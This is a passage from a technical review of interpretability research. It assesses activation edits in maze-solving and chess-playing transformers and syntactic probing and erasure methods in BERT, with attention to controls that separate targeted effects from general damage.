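In one example, the researchers made Terry behave as if cells (1,2) and (1,3) were connected. They ran the maze through the first layer and used the autoencoder to turn the activation at each semicolon into features. They then raised feature 250, which encodes this connection, from zero to its highest observed value in a small dataset. They converted the features back into activations and let the remaining layers produce a path.

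If x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of an activation, fₖ the current value of feature k, dₖ its direction and c the new value, the edited activation is

x′ = x̂ + (c − fₖ)dₖ

Removing a connection means setting c to 0. The edit therefore adds a vector whose length depends on how active the feature already is. Replacing the activations with unedited reconstructions did not change the path, so the new path came from the change to the feature and not from reconstruction error.

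They changed the feature at every semicolon, because a connection missing from the text has no semicolon of its own. This made little difference for removals, since the feature is almost always exactly 0 at the semicolons of other connections.

The experiment used 200 examples for each connection and counted only those in which the original path was correct. An edit succeeded if the network then behaved as the altered maze requires. A damaged network would rarely produce an unbroken path through a passage that the text does not mention. But the score is informative only when the edit changes the correct path, because otherwise a network unaffected by the edit would also succeed.

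In a maze without loops, removing a connection on the path leaves no path. The removal tests therefore appear to start from text that lists an extra connection, which the edit then removes.

In Terry, switching features on changed the path correctly more often than switching them off. In Stan, switching on the specific feature at unrelated semicolons worked in 35% of cases, and every removal failed. But Stan already fails on text with the additional connection even without edits, so only Terry's results are evidence of an asymmetry.

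Additions mostly worked less well when Spies and colleagues set the feature to a fixed value of 10 instead. For one connection they illustrate, the feature's highest value on real mazes was 4.665 in Terry and 12.012 in Stan, so 10 is more than twice the natural maximum in Terry but within the natural range in Stan.

### More connections than in training

Stan's 35% success rate is the main evidence for the claim that a network can handle more connections in its activations than were present in training, even though it fails when the input text lists that many. A later abstract by Spies and colleagues makes this claim about the models in general, but the contrast is clear only for Stan, because rotary embeddings let Terry handle some longer inputs.

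Stan's failure on the text probably has little to do with the maze itself. An extra connection takes four tokens, so it shifts the start, target and path four positions later, where Stan's position vectors may be untrained. In an example with 35 connections, Stan's first-layer heads gathered the right cells up to position 100, the semicolon of the 25th connection. After that, they gathered the cells of the preceding connection. A loop-free 5 × 5 maze in which every cell is reachable has 24 connections. The edit avoids these problems because it adds no tokens.

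The edit that adds a connection creates activations that no input produces. A semicolon normally encodes only the connection before it. After the edit, every semicolon also encodes the added one, as if the text had listed that connection about two dozen times, each time merged with a different one. In about a third of cases, Stan's later layers still produced the right path for the altered maze.

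The network has to work out a route that uses the new connection, which neither damage nor a dormant circuit explains well. More likely, the later layers collect connections from all the semicolons without depending much on which semicolon encodes which connection, or on how many there are. That would let them respond sensibly to combinations that never appeared in training.

It also shows a limit of judging edits by how natural they are. To pass Grant and colleagues' test, the edited activations would have to resemble those that Stan produces on the longer text. If an edit reproduced all of those activations exactly, Stan would fail as it does on that text.

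The other 65% of cases are harder to interpret. Stan may have kept to the original path, which would suggest the edit was too weak or fell in the behavioural null-space. Or it may have produced a broken path, which would suggest damage. Counting these two outcomes separately would show which is more common.

### Why removing a connection might be harder

Spies and colleagues suggest that the network may rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. This can't be the whole explanation, because if a single feature were the only sign of a connection, deleting it should remove the connection as reliably as activating it adds one.

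The explanation is more plausible if a copy of the information survives the edit. Removing a feature at the semicolon leaves the tokens for the two cells unchanged, so later attention heads could gather the information from them again, much as Othello-GPT may restore the colour of an edited disc. Spies and colleagues also found that many other features were active alongside a given connection, including some related to the path.

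Let a be the edited feature for a connection and b a copy that the edit does not reach. Each is 1 if the connection is present and 0 if it is absent. When researchers add a connection, b stays 0 because the text never mentioned it, and when they remove one, b stays 1. The edit's effect depends on how later layers combine a and b.

| Later layers treat the connection as present if | Switching a on, with b = 0 | Switching a off, with b = 1 |
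|---|---|---|
| a is present | works | works |
| b is present | fails | fails |
| either is present | works | fails |
| both are present | fails | works |

The explanation in the third row matches the direction of the asymmetry in Terry. If that explanation is right, failed removals should mostly produce paths that still run through the deleted connection, and the connection should reappear in later layers' activations. Blocking later attention to the two cell tokens should make removals more successful.

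*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing one French-specific feature in the language model Gemma 3 stopped it from producing French but left its comprehension of French intact. This makes it plausible that deleting a feature from the maze networks also leaves related information behind, but it is not direct evidence that this happens.

Removals may also fail because switching off the feature creates an unnatural activation. Zero is a normal value for the feature, which is zero at nearly all other semicolons. But every semicolon in a real input follows a connection, and Terry has only one feature for the connection being removed, so switching it off leaves a semicolon that encodes no connection. If this disrupts the later layers, failed removals should tend to produce broken paths instead of paths through the deleted connection.

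Replacing the semicolon's activation with a more natural one should then help. The replacement could come from a semicolon that follows another connection in the same maze, or from a run on the maze without the connection. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) partially controlled a different kind of maze-solving network by combining activations from separate runs. Spies and colleagues did something close to the second option when they replaced the outputs of attention heads with averages from mazes without the connection, but they checked which features changed, not whether the network took a different path.

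*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) also found that setting features to zero was ineffective, and that suppressing the knowledge required negative values. This is easier to explain by copies of the information remaining elsewhere in the activation than by zero being an unnatural value. These features are never negative on real inputs, so a negative value is even less natural than zero, but it can counteract the remaining copies.

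The additions may also have been stronger than the removals. Suppose a later attention head spreads its attention evenly over 24 semicolons. A natural connection has its feature at value f at one semicolon, so it contributes f/24 to the head's output. An added connection has value c at all 24, so it contributes c, which is 24 times as much if c equals f. A removal can take away only the natural f/24. If the head attended only to the semicolon with the natural feature, the two contributions would be equal, so the difference depends on how the heads distribute their attention. If strength is the cause, switching a feature on at a single semicolon should work about as poorly as switching it off.

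Later layers may still process presence and absence differently. The network may have no feature for a missing connection, unlike Othello-GPT, which has a direction for "empty". Researchers would then have nothing to switch on to remove a connection. If this explains the asymmetry, a network trained on text that also lists walls should develop features for walls, and switching one on should block a passage as reliably as switching on a connection opens one. The asymmetry in Terry should also persist when additions and removals are equally strong.

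Leftover copies seem the most likely explanation because the edit leaves the original cell tokens in place. However, the difference in strength is the easiest to test and could account for much of the asymmetry. If there are leftover copies, activating a connection's feature can be enough to change the path even though Terry does not need that feature to solve an ordinary maze.

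## Chess models: edited boards and a test that edits nothing

Removing a piece from a chess network's activations works much better than removing a connection from the maze networks' activations, which often failed. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) removed a piece by subtracting a fixed vector at several layers. About nine in ten of the network's moves were then legal on a board without the piece.

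Balogh and Jelasity (2026) seem to contradict this in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 chess networks and concluded that, in most of them, the board a probe decodes has no causal role in predicting the next move. They tested this without editing any activations, by having a program play legal moves that made the probe's board as wrong as possible and counting how often the network replied with an illegal move.

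### Removing a piece

Karvonen trained networks with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The input is ordinary chess notation (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3), one character at a time, and both networks produce legal moves more than 99% of the time. A linear probe for each square classifies it as empty or as holding one of six kinds of piece belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, which makes 13 classes. The best probes were right for 99.1% of squares in the smaller network and 99.6% in the larger one, compared with about 75% in untrained copies.

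If a random piece disappears from a chessboard, most moves stay legal, so a network that did not respond to the edit would still score well. Karvonen therefore removed the piece that the network was about to move. If that was the pawn on c2, the edit was

x′ = x − αp

where p is the probe's vector for "my pawn on c2", scaled to length 1. The best results came from α = 1.5 at four layers of the smaller network and α = 2 at five layers of the larger one. If α was too small, the network still moved the missing piece, and if it was too large, the network produced random characters.

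The table gives the share of legal moves in 5,000 positions, with five moves sampled in each.

| Network | Edited board, before the edit | Edited board, after the edit | Original board, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 41.0% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 16 layers | 40.5% | 92.0% | 85.4% |

The rise from about 41% to about 91% could have come from an edit that merely suppressed the moves of the pawn on c2. Such an edit would score well because removing the pawn makes its own moves illegal but affects few others.

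The last column helps to rule this out. Some moves, such as moving the queen to the vacated square, are legal only once the piece is gone. In the larger network, 92.0% of moves were legal on the edited board and 85.4% on the original, so at least 6.6% were legal only on the edited board, compared with at most 0.1% before the edit. Suppressing the pawn's moves would not produce these new ones. General damage would not explain them either, because it should scatter illegal moves across the board. Of the 14.6% of moves that were illegal on the original board, at least 45% were legal with that one piece removed.

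Karvonen also edited the smaller network at one layer at a time, with larger values of α.

| Layer edited | Legal on the edited board | Change from no edit, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0% | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6% | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4% | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5% | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2% | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8% | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5% | +1.5 |

The figure was 41.0% without any edit. Edits at the first two layers made it much worse, a clear sign of damage. The edit at the last layer hardly changed the figure, probably because that edit comes too late, as in Othello-GPT. There is good evidence of use only in the middle layers.

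Even there the edit is imprecise. After Karvonen erased the pawn on c2, the probe also detected the other white pawns less clearly. Also adding the vector for an empty square lowered the success rate, though it should have brought the activation closer to that of a real empty square. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* reports that gradient edits did worse than plain subtraction too.

Karvonen tried a range of scales for each position, and about 98% of the time at least one of them made the moves legal. This figure is an upper bound because the search uses the legality of the moves to choose the scale. Davis and Sukthankar found in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)* (2025) that the scale should shrink exponentially as the input gets longer to keep the output valid. A single fixed scale may therefore be too strong in some positions and too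 weak in others.

### A random vector of the same length

Karvonen compared the edited network only with the unedited one. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, added the missing control. They trained a 12-layer network on 94 million Lichess games and also removed the piece that it was about to move. The edit raised the average share of probability that the network gave to legal continuations on the edited board from 41.0% to 88.8%.

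They then added random vectors of the same length as the probe's vector. The network's top prediction stayed the same in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% with the probe's vector, so the length of the edit alone cannot explain the effect.

However, a random vector is an easy control to pass. Activations in this network have 768 dimensions, and a random vector typically has only about 1/√768, or 3.6%, of its length along any particular direction, so it barely moves the activation along any direction that later layers depend on. A harder control would subtract the probe's vector for another piece on the board and check that the network still moves the original piece.

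Davis and colleagues also tried adding a natural activation, taken from six tokens later in the same game and scaled to the same length. The share of probability on legal continuations fell to 55.0% for the current board and reached only 62.0% for the later one. They suggest that this vector contains too much information. The sum of two natural activations is also not necessarily natural. Six tokens are normally three moves, so this sum combines two boards with different players to move.

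One of their examples is harder to explain by suppression. After 1.e4 d5, the network gave 75.8% of its probability to capturing the black pawn with the pawn on e4. The edit moved two black pawns so that they blocked the e4 pawn and left it nothing to capture. The network then gave almost no probability to moving the e4 pawn and 76% to moving the pawn on d2. The edit used no vector for either white pawn, so the change must have come from how the network combines the squares. This is only one position, but repeating this kind of edit across many positions would be a better test than removing the piece about to move.

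Davis and colleagues collected different move sequences that end in the same board. They found that the resulting activations point in more similar directions than those of unrelated games, increasingly so in deeper layers. They therefore had much of what they needed to check whether their edited activations are natural, which they could have done by comparing an edited activation with those of real games that reach the target board.

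### Adding skill

Karvonen also edited a property other than the board, the strength of the players. The skill vector is the average activation in 2,000 games by strong players minus the average in 2,000 games by weak players. Karvonen added this vector at every position in the input and had the network play 5,000 games against the lowest level of Stockfish, a chess engine. Some games began with 20 random moves. The table gives win rates, with a draw counting as half a win.

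| Network and starting position | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The networks learned to predict human moves rather than to win. Karvonen suggests that 20 random moves make a game look like one between weak players, so the network predicts weak moves. A skill probe supports this, classifying 99.4% of such games as low-skill. If so, adding the skill vector would restore ability the network already had.

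Damage is unlikely to make a network win 2.6 times as often, but it is a more plausible explanation for the losses after subtracting the vector. Karvonen required at least 98% of moves to remain legal, which rules out severe damage, but a damaged network could still play bad moves that are legal.

The sizes of the edits also differ. The best additions used a tenth of the skill vector at each of four or five layers. If later layers carry the additions forward and the vector is similar at each layer, the total is 0.4 or 0.5 of the natural difference between strong and weak players. For the subtractions, the same calculation gives 1.0 in the smaller network and 1.5 in the larger. By this estimate, the edits that produced the losses were two and a half to three times as large as those that produced the gains. No control used another vector of the same length.

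The successful edit also represents something very rare in the training data, a game that opens with 20 random moves and continues with strong play. The edit is useful because it separates a random opening from the weak play that normally follows.

### Attacking the probe with legal moves

Balogh and Jelasity wanted to know whether a network is sound, meaning that it produces a legal move after every legal sequence of moves. They trained one network for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contain random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The other three contain, respectively, 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games between Stockfish and other engines, and the 16 million Lichess games that Karvonen used.

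*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) uses a notation that gives the starting and destination squares of each move, such as e2e4, with one token per square. The paper points out that researchers can then use simple prompts to test what a network has tracked, without changing the network. For example, they can give it a starting square and see whether it predicts a destination that the piece there can reach.

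The usual training objective is to predict the next token of each game. A second objective trains the network to spread its probability evenly over all legal next tokens, which teaches the rules more directly. Balogh and Jelasity trained networks on each objective, both with and without a jointly trained linear board probe. For the networks trained without a probe, they trained one afterwards on 50,000 games.

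In each test, the network plays Black and always chooses its most probable move. An attacking program plays White, starting from one of 1,000 ten-move openings taken from the training games. The probe-based attack tries every legal move a after the game so far, s, and chooses

a* = argmax L(probe(x(s, a)), board(s, a))

where x(s, a) is the network's last-layer activation after the move, board(s, a) is the true board, and L is the probe's loss. A gradient edit searches for an activation that changes the probe's output, whereas this attack searches for a legal game that makes the probe's output wrong. Every activation comes from a real input, so the attack cannot create the impossible combinations that an edit can.

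The direct attack on legality chooses the move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. Of the three other programs, one chooses a random legal move, one chooses the legal move to which the network gives the lowest probability, and one chooses the legal move to which it gives the highest. An attack succeeds if the network plays an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game is over.

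The table gives the results for next-token training on random games. Dividing the success rate by the average game length gives the failures per 100 moves.

| White's moves | 500,000 games: success | Average length | Failures per 100 moves | 10 million games: success | Average length | Failures per 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack on legality | 0.996 | 20.9 | 4.8 | 0.972 | 51.5 | 1.9 |
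| Probe-based attack | 0.886 | 46.1 | 1.9 | 0.541 | 43.9 | 1.2 |
| Random | 0.954 | 79.0 | 1.2 | 0.673 | 106.5 | 0.6 |
| Least probable | 0.946 | 73.0 | 1.3 | 0.516 | 96.7 | 0.5 |
| Most probable | 0.419 | 45.3 | 0.9 | 0.172 | 46.7 | 0.4 |

The direct attack shows that the networks are not sound. The network trained on 10 million games plays legal moves 99.86% of the time in ordinary random games, but the attack succeeds against it in 97.2% of games. This is strong evidence that the network has not fully learned the rules, but it does not show whether the errors come from how it encodes the board or how it uses that encoding.

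The probe-based attack is meant to settle that. If the network chose its moves using the decoded board, a less accurate board should lead to more illegal replies. The attack made the probe less accurate, but it succeeded in fewer games than random play did. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the causal link between the decoded board and the network's moves is weak.

### Shorter games give fewer chances to fail

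The comparison with random play is misleading because the games differ in length. Against the network trained on 10 million games, games lasted 43.9 moves on average with the probe-based attack and 106.5 with random play, and the network has fewer chances to fail in a shorter game. Per move, the probe-based attack caused about twice as many failures as random play against that network, and about 1.6 times as many against the network trained on 500,000 games.

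Random games are also more likely to run past 150 moves, the longest length in the training data. Beyond that point, many of the networks suddenly become very unreliable. Balogh and Jelasity see this as evidence against an abstract encoding of the board. But their networks encode token positions in the same way as the maze network Stan, which also failed on long inputs. When they repeated the experiments with a LLaMA architecture, which uses rotary embeddings, some networks did predict legal moves beyond 150 moves.

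They also counted illegal moves and wrongly predicted endings separately. For next-token training on random games, the probe-based attack produced an illegal move in 0.700, 0.385 and 0.134 of games as the dataset grew, compared with 0.609, 0.298 and 0.093 for random play. The probe-based attack had the higher rate in 11 of the 12 networks trained on random games, though in one the difference was only 0.001. Illegal moves and wrongly predicted endings account for nearly all of the attack's successes, but for only 0.257 of random play's 0.673 success rate against the network trained on 10 million games. Failures in overlong games may make up much of the rest.

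These results don't establish that the decoded board causes the replies. Playing the least probable legal move, which doesn't use the probe, produced illegal moves in an even larger share of games (0.803, 0.611 and 0.256). The probe-based attack may therefore work only because it leads to unusual positions. A legal move changes the board, the history and the length of the game together, so this method can't isolate the board's effect as an edit can.

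The results fit the paper's conclusion better for networks trained on human games. Against the next-token network trained on Lichess games, the probe-based attack succeeded in about 6% of games, random play in 10.7% and the direct attack in about 39%. When the games began with 60 random moves, these rates rose to 24.5%, 49.5% and 86.4%. The three methods ranked in the same order against the LLaMA version.

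The attack is also poorly targeted, even against a network that uses the board. It maximises the error over all 64 squares, but only a few squares usually decide whether a particular reply is legal. It considers only the position after White's next move, without testing whether the wrong squares matter for Black's reply. A more specific attack would search for moves after which the network's likely reply is legal on the decoded board but illegal on the real one.

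### Reading the last layer

Balogh and Jelasity support their conclusion by comparing the gradients of the probe's loss and the next-token loss at the last layer. The average cosine distance between these gradients ranged from 0.966 to 1.000, where 1 means they are at right angles. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the probe and the prediction rely on independent parts of the activation.

This is what we should expect at the last layer even if the network uses the board. Suppose an activation contains a number b that encodes whether a pawn stands on c2, and a middle layer uses b to compute a score s for moving that pawn. The final activation contains both b and s. The probe's result depends only on b and the output depends only on s, so their gradients are at right angles, although s was computed from b. Changing b at the last layer would not affect the move, but changing it before the middle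 layer would. An average distance near 1 could also come from positive and negative cosines that cancel out across games.

Training the probe jointly with the network has a similar limitation. With next-token training on 10 million games, joint training raised the probe's accuracy on squares with pieces from 88.1% to 100.0%, but the direct attack still succeeded in 97.6% of games, compared with 97.2% without joint training. The joint objective puts the board in the last layer, too late for the network to compute moves from it, and does little to train earlier layers to use the board better.

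If wrong boards caused the errors, the network's illegal moves should be legal on the decoded board. During the probe-based attack, 38.6% of illegal moves were legal on the decoded board for next-token training on 500,000 random games, 14.4% for 10 million, and 19.3% for the Lichess games. Most of the illegal moves were therefore also illegal on the decoded board.

This is good evidence that errors in the decoded board do not explain most illegal moves. But a network can represent the board correctly and still apply the rules badly. Two of the most common types of error were moving a piece that cannot move and a mixed group that includes jumping over pieces and invalid castling. Balogh and Jelasity note that an illegal move clearly points to a wrong board only when it starts from an empty square or moves an opponent's piece.

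### Whether the results conflict

The two studies differ in several ways that might explain their conclusions, and the network that Davis and colleagues trained helps to separate them.

| | Karvonen | Davis and colleagues | Balogh and Jelasity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | 16 million human | 94 million human | Six datasets, including Karvonen's |
| One token | A character | A square | A square |
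| Probe labels | Mine and yours | White and black | White and black |
| Layers | 8 and 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Probe reads the board | Best at layer 6 of 8 and 12 of 16 | Best at layers 7 and 8 | At the last layer only |

Notation probably does not explain the difference, because Davis and colleagues' edits worked with the same tokenization of moves and the same kinds of probe labels that Balogh and Jelasity used. But notation does affect how convincing an edit is. When each square is a token, subtracting the vector for a piece on c2 might directly lower the score of the token c2. In Karvonen's notation, a pawn's move from c2 to c3 is written "c3", so the edit cannot work by suppressing the name of the starting square.

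The choice of layer matters more. Karvonen's edits worked in 85.5% of cases at the fifth of eight layers and made almost no difference at the last. A probe at the last layer could decode the board that earlier layers used, even though changing it there would no longer affect the move. The two studies are therefore compatible for networks trained on human games, provided that "no causal role" refers to the last layer. Balogh and Jelasity are also more cautious in their main text than in their abstract, describing the causal connection as "limited".

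Neither Karvonen nor Davis and colleagues provide evidence from edits to networks trained on random chess games. Balogh and Jelasity have published their models, so researchers could remove pieces at each layer and compare the effect with that of an equally long vector for an unrelated piece. If the edits fail in the middle layers too, the case against a causal role will be much stronger.

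## Grammar in language models: separating a targeted effect from damage

If researchers edit a language model's representation of a sentence's grammatical structure and the model then predicts different words, many kinds of disturbance could have caused the change. Grammar has no list of legal moves, as a board game does, that researchers could check the predictions against to detect a damaged network. Researchers who study grammar have therefore had to develop controls, such as a second edit that should do similar damage without having the intended effect.

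### Editing the reading of an ambiguous sentence

*What if This Modified That?* uses sentences with two valid readings, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling." If the woman saw both the boy and the dog, the missing word is "were". If she saw only the boy, a new clause begins at "the dog" and the missing word is "was".

Tucker, Qian and Levy edited BERT, a language model that predicts missing words from the words on both sides. They used probes that predict a sentence's parse tree, a diagram of which words belong together. A depth probe predicts how far down the tree each word is, and a distance probe predicts how many steps separate each pair of words. For each possible reading of a sentence, they used gradient descent to change the activations at one layer so that the probe's output moved closer to the tree for that reading. The later layers then predicted the missing word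 from the edited activations.

Edits made with a three-layer distance probe raised the probability of plural verbs more when they targeted the "were" reading than when they targeted the "was" reading. This held at layers 4 to 21. Edits made with the depth probe had no consistent effect.

Both edits start from the same sentence and use the same probe, so comparing the two readings controls for damage common to both. In a version of BERT trained to answer questions, the choice of layer affected the answers more than the choice of reading did, as we would expect from damage. Tucker, Qian and Levy concluded that this model may not use syntax.

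The control doesn't rule out a hidden pathway that responds differently to the two edits. Nothing kept the edits close to natural activations either, because the descent stopped only after 5,000 steps without improvement. A natural activation for the "was" reading would have been easy to obtain, since a comma after "the boy" makes that reading much more likely.

### Copies that the probe ignores

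In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) revised the negative result for the question-answering model. They suspected that BERT stores syntax more than once and that the probe had learned to read a copy that the later layers don't use.

To test for copies, they estimated how much information the activations contain about each word's depth in the parse tree. In the question-answering model, the first half of each activation contained 2.7 nats (a unit of information), the second half 2.8, and the whole activation 2.8. Each half therefore contains nearly all the information about depth that the whole does.

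To solve this, they hid a random part of the activation from the probe at each training step, so it had to learn to use every copy. Edits made with these dropout probes had larger effects. The question-answering model now shifted its answers towards the intended reading, clearly in one set of test sentences and more weakly in two others.

Dropout would also make the edit more natural in the two-dimensional example, where ordinary training never corrects the probe's weights along (1, −1). Hiding one coordinate turns a natural activation (t, t) into (t, 0) or (0, t), which vary along (1, −1). Training then favours equal weights on both coordinates, and the gradient edit moves (−1, −1) towards (1, 1) instead of towards (1, −1). Whether this happens in BERT depends on how its copies are arranged, and that arrangement may be much less regular.

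Tucker and colleagues also improved the model's answers to questions about sentences like "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green", where only the verb shows that the cabinet was green and not the keys. They did this by editing the activations towards the correct parse, and damage would rarely improve the answers. But with the highest dropout rates, reducing the probe's loss to its lowest value made the answers worse again. Tucker and colleagues suspect that these edits produced off-distribution activations, though they did not test this.

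### Removing random directions

Another way to test whether a model uses a property is to erase it from the model's activations. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear probe for the property, removes the activation's components along the probe's weight vectors, and trains a new probe on what is left. It repeats this until no linear probe can do noticeably better than always guessing the most common class.

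Removing many directions from an activation could hurt the model whatever those directions encode. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech (12 classes, such as noun and verb) from BERT's final layer, its accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.12% to 61.92%. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, 264, and accuracy fell only to 89.65%. The initial accuracy was high because BERT could see the word it was predicting.

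The errors are also consistent with the loss of part-of-speech information in particular. In a version of the test that hid the word from BERT, erasing this information lowered accuracy by 74 percentage points for conjunctions but by only 9 for nouns. The model began to predict words of the wrong part of speech, such as "rotate" in place of "and". Erasing information about where phrases start did not lower accuracy, which was 94.00% before and 94.21% after, even though a probe could detect these starts 85% of the time.

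The random control is valid only if removing equal numbers of directions does equal general damage, which is often not the case. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) shows this by repeating the experiment with INLP and with mean projection, which removes one direction per class, based on the difference between that class's average activation and the average of the rest. The table gives the results with the word hidden, where BERT's original accuracy was 56.98%. The cosine columns compare the activations before and after the change.

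| Property and method | Directions | Cosine, property removed | Cosine, random removal | Accuracy, property removed | Accuracy, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, INLP | 240 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 33.29% | 54.29% |
| Fine part of speech, INLP | 900 | 0.47 | −0.03 | 13.94% | 4.67% |
| Grammatical role, INLP | 738 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 16.96% | 9.24% |
| Part of speech, mean projection | 12 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 48.56% | 56.87% |
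| Fine part of speech, mean projection | 45 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 34.20% | 56.69% |
| Grammatical role, mean projection | 41 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 44.61% | 56.70% |

For fine-grained part of speech and grammatical role, the random control did more harm than INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP cannot establish a causal link in these cases. However, the control removed much more from the activations than INLP did. INLP's directions overlap heavily, so removing 738 of them eliminated only 425 independent dimensions. Random directions hardly overlap. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 random directions leaves about 30, and removing 900 leaves none. The accuracy of 4.67% is therefore probably what BERT achieves with a blank activation.

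Elazar and colleagues report the same figure, 4.67%, for erasing grammatical role with the word hidden and for its random control. Both edits probably wiped the entire activation, in which case the comparison can't show anything about grammatical role.

With mean projection, by contrast, the control moves the activation too little. Removing r random directions from d dimensions leaves a cosine of about √(1 − r/d) between the original and edited activations, which is 0.97 for 41 of 768. Removing the 41 directions for grammatical role leaves a cosine of 0.81, because natural activations vary much more along those directions than along random ones. For a projection, these cosines mean that the edit moves the activation by about 59% of its length and the control moves it by about 24%. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues treat the control's small effect as evidence that mean projection is precise, but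 a control that moves the activation less than half as far should do less damage whether or not mean projection is precise.

A better control would remove random directions until the activation had moved as far as it does in the probe-guided edit. Even then, the two edits might leave the activation at different distances from natural activations, because these vary little in some directions and widely in others.

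The comparison between methods is more informative than the random control. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tested LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, as well as INLP. Erasing grammatical role lowered accuracy by 8.8 points with LEACE and 40.0 with INLP. At least three-quarters of INLP's effect must therefore come from something other than removing linear information about grammatical role. INLP could also be removing nonlinear information about the same property, but damage to unrelated information seems more likely. These results come from a single run of each experiment, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say other runs were similar.

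### Giving the label back

Elazar and colleagues used another control to check for unrelated losses. After erasing a property, they attached its correct label to the activation and retrained the output layer. If the erasure had removed only that property, the label should restore the model's accuracy. For part of speech, accuracy rose to 97.26%, above the original 94.12%, partly because retraining with labels helps even an unedited model. For grammatical role, accuracy reached only 73.78%, so INLP had removed other information too. In Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' version, the label restored accuracy to 87.06% after INLP and to 96.75% after mean projection.

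This control tests whether the necessary information is still present. It doesn't test whether the original output layer could have used that information, because retraining lets the layer adapt to activations it wasn't trained on. An erasure that moved every activation far off-distribution but preserved the remaining information would pass. The original model might still fail on those activations, and it would then look as if the model depended on the erased property.

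### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, check the edited activation directly before looking at the model's behaviour. They use probes that play no part in the edit to measure whether it fully changed the target property (completeness) and whether it left other properties alone (selectivity).

Their test sentences resemble "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The target property is the number of the subject, "boy". The property that should stay the same is the number of "keys", which has no bearing on the verb. The scores are

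completeness = 1 − d(p_after, p_goal)

selectivity = 1 − d(q_after, q_before)/m

reliability = 2CS/(C + S)

where p is the judging probe's output for the subject and q is its output for the other noun. The distance d is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and m is the largest distance possible from q_before. C and S are completeness and selectivity. If the edit should make the subject plural, completeness is simply the probability that the judging probe gives to "plural". If the edit should erase number, the goal is 50% for each value, and a scaling factor makes completeness 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the probability of "plural". An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but hardly any completeness, so its reliability is close to 0.

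Canby and colleagues used 40% of their sentences to train the judging probes, another 40% to train the probes for the edits, and the rest for testing. In ordinary text, the subject and a nearby noun often have the same grammatical number, so a probe trained to detect one noun's number may partly detect the other's. To prevent this, Canby and colleagues trained the judging probes on sentences selected so that the two numbers were independent. On unedited activations from the final layer, these probes were right 99.4% of the time for the subject and 88.4% for the other noun.

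The table gives the scores in the final layer, with each method at the strength that maximises its reliability. AlterRep uses INLP's classifiers to push activations across the decision boundaries to the property's other value, instead of erasing the property. RLACE, like INLP, is a linear erasure method.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | Gradient edit | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
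| Projected gradient descent | Gradient edit | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Gradient edit | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| AlterRep | Linear edit | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| INLP | Erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The gradient edits changed the subject's number far more completely than the erasure methods removed it, but they also changed the reading of the other noun much more, so they were only slightly more reliable overall. They were the most reliable method in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was more reliable only in the last three layers. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* warns that more powerful edits disturb more besides their target. This seems to matter most in late layers, where simple linear edits are enough.

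Part of the low selectivity may come from the editing probes' training data. Canby and colleagues left in the natural correlation between the two nouns' grammatical number, as most researchers would have to. A gradient edit that makes the subject plural may therefore also push the other noun towards plural.

BERT's behaviour provides some evidence that does not depend on the judging probes. Before any edit, it chose the correct verb form 98.62% of the time. General damage should bring this closer to 50%, the rate for random guessing, but at most strengths AlterRep brought it almost to zero, which means BERT was consistently choosing the verb that matched the edited subject. Gradient edits could do the same, but only at strengths above those in the table, where they disturbed the other noun even more. These edits were made in the final layer, so the result shows that BERT's output stage responds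 to the edited direction, but not that earlier layers use it to work out agreement.

### What a judging probe can tell us about an edited activation

Canby and colleagues trained the judging probes only on natural activations. When an edit moves an activation elsewhere, the probe's output is an extrapolation.

In the two-dimensional example, three judging probes, σ(4x₁), σ(2x₁ + 2x₂) and σ(4x₂), give identical outputs on every natural activation. They all give a real black piece at (1, 1) a 0.98 probability of being black. But for an edit from (−1, −1) to (1, −1), they give completeness scores of 0.98, 0.50 and 0.02, respectively.

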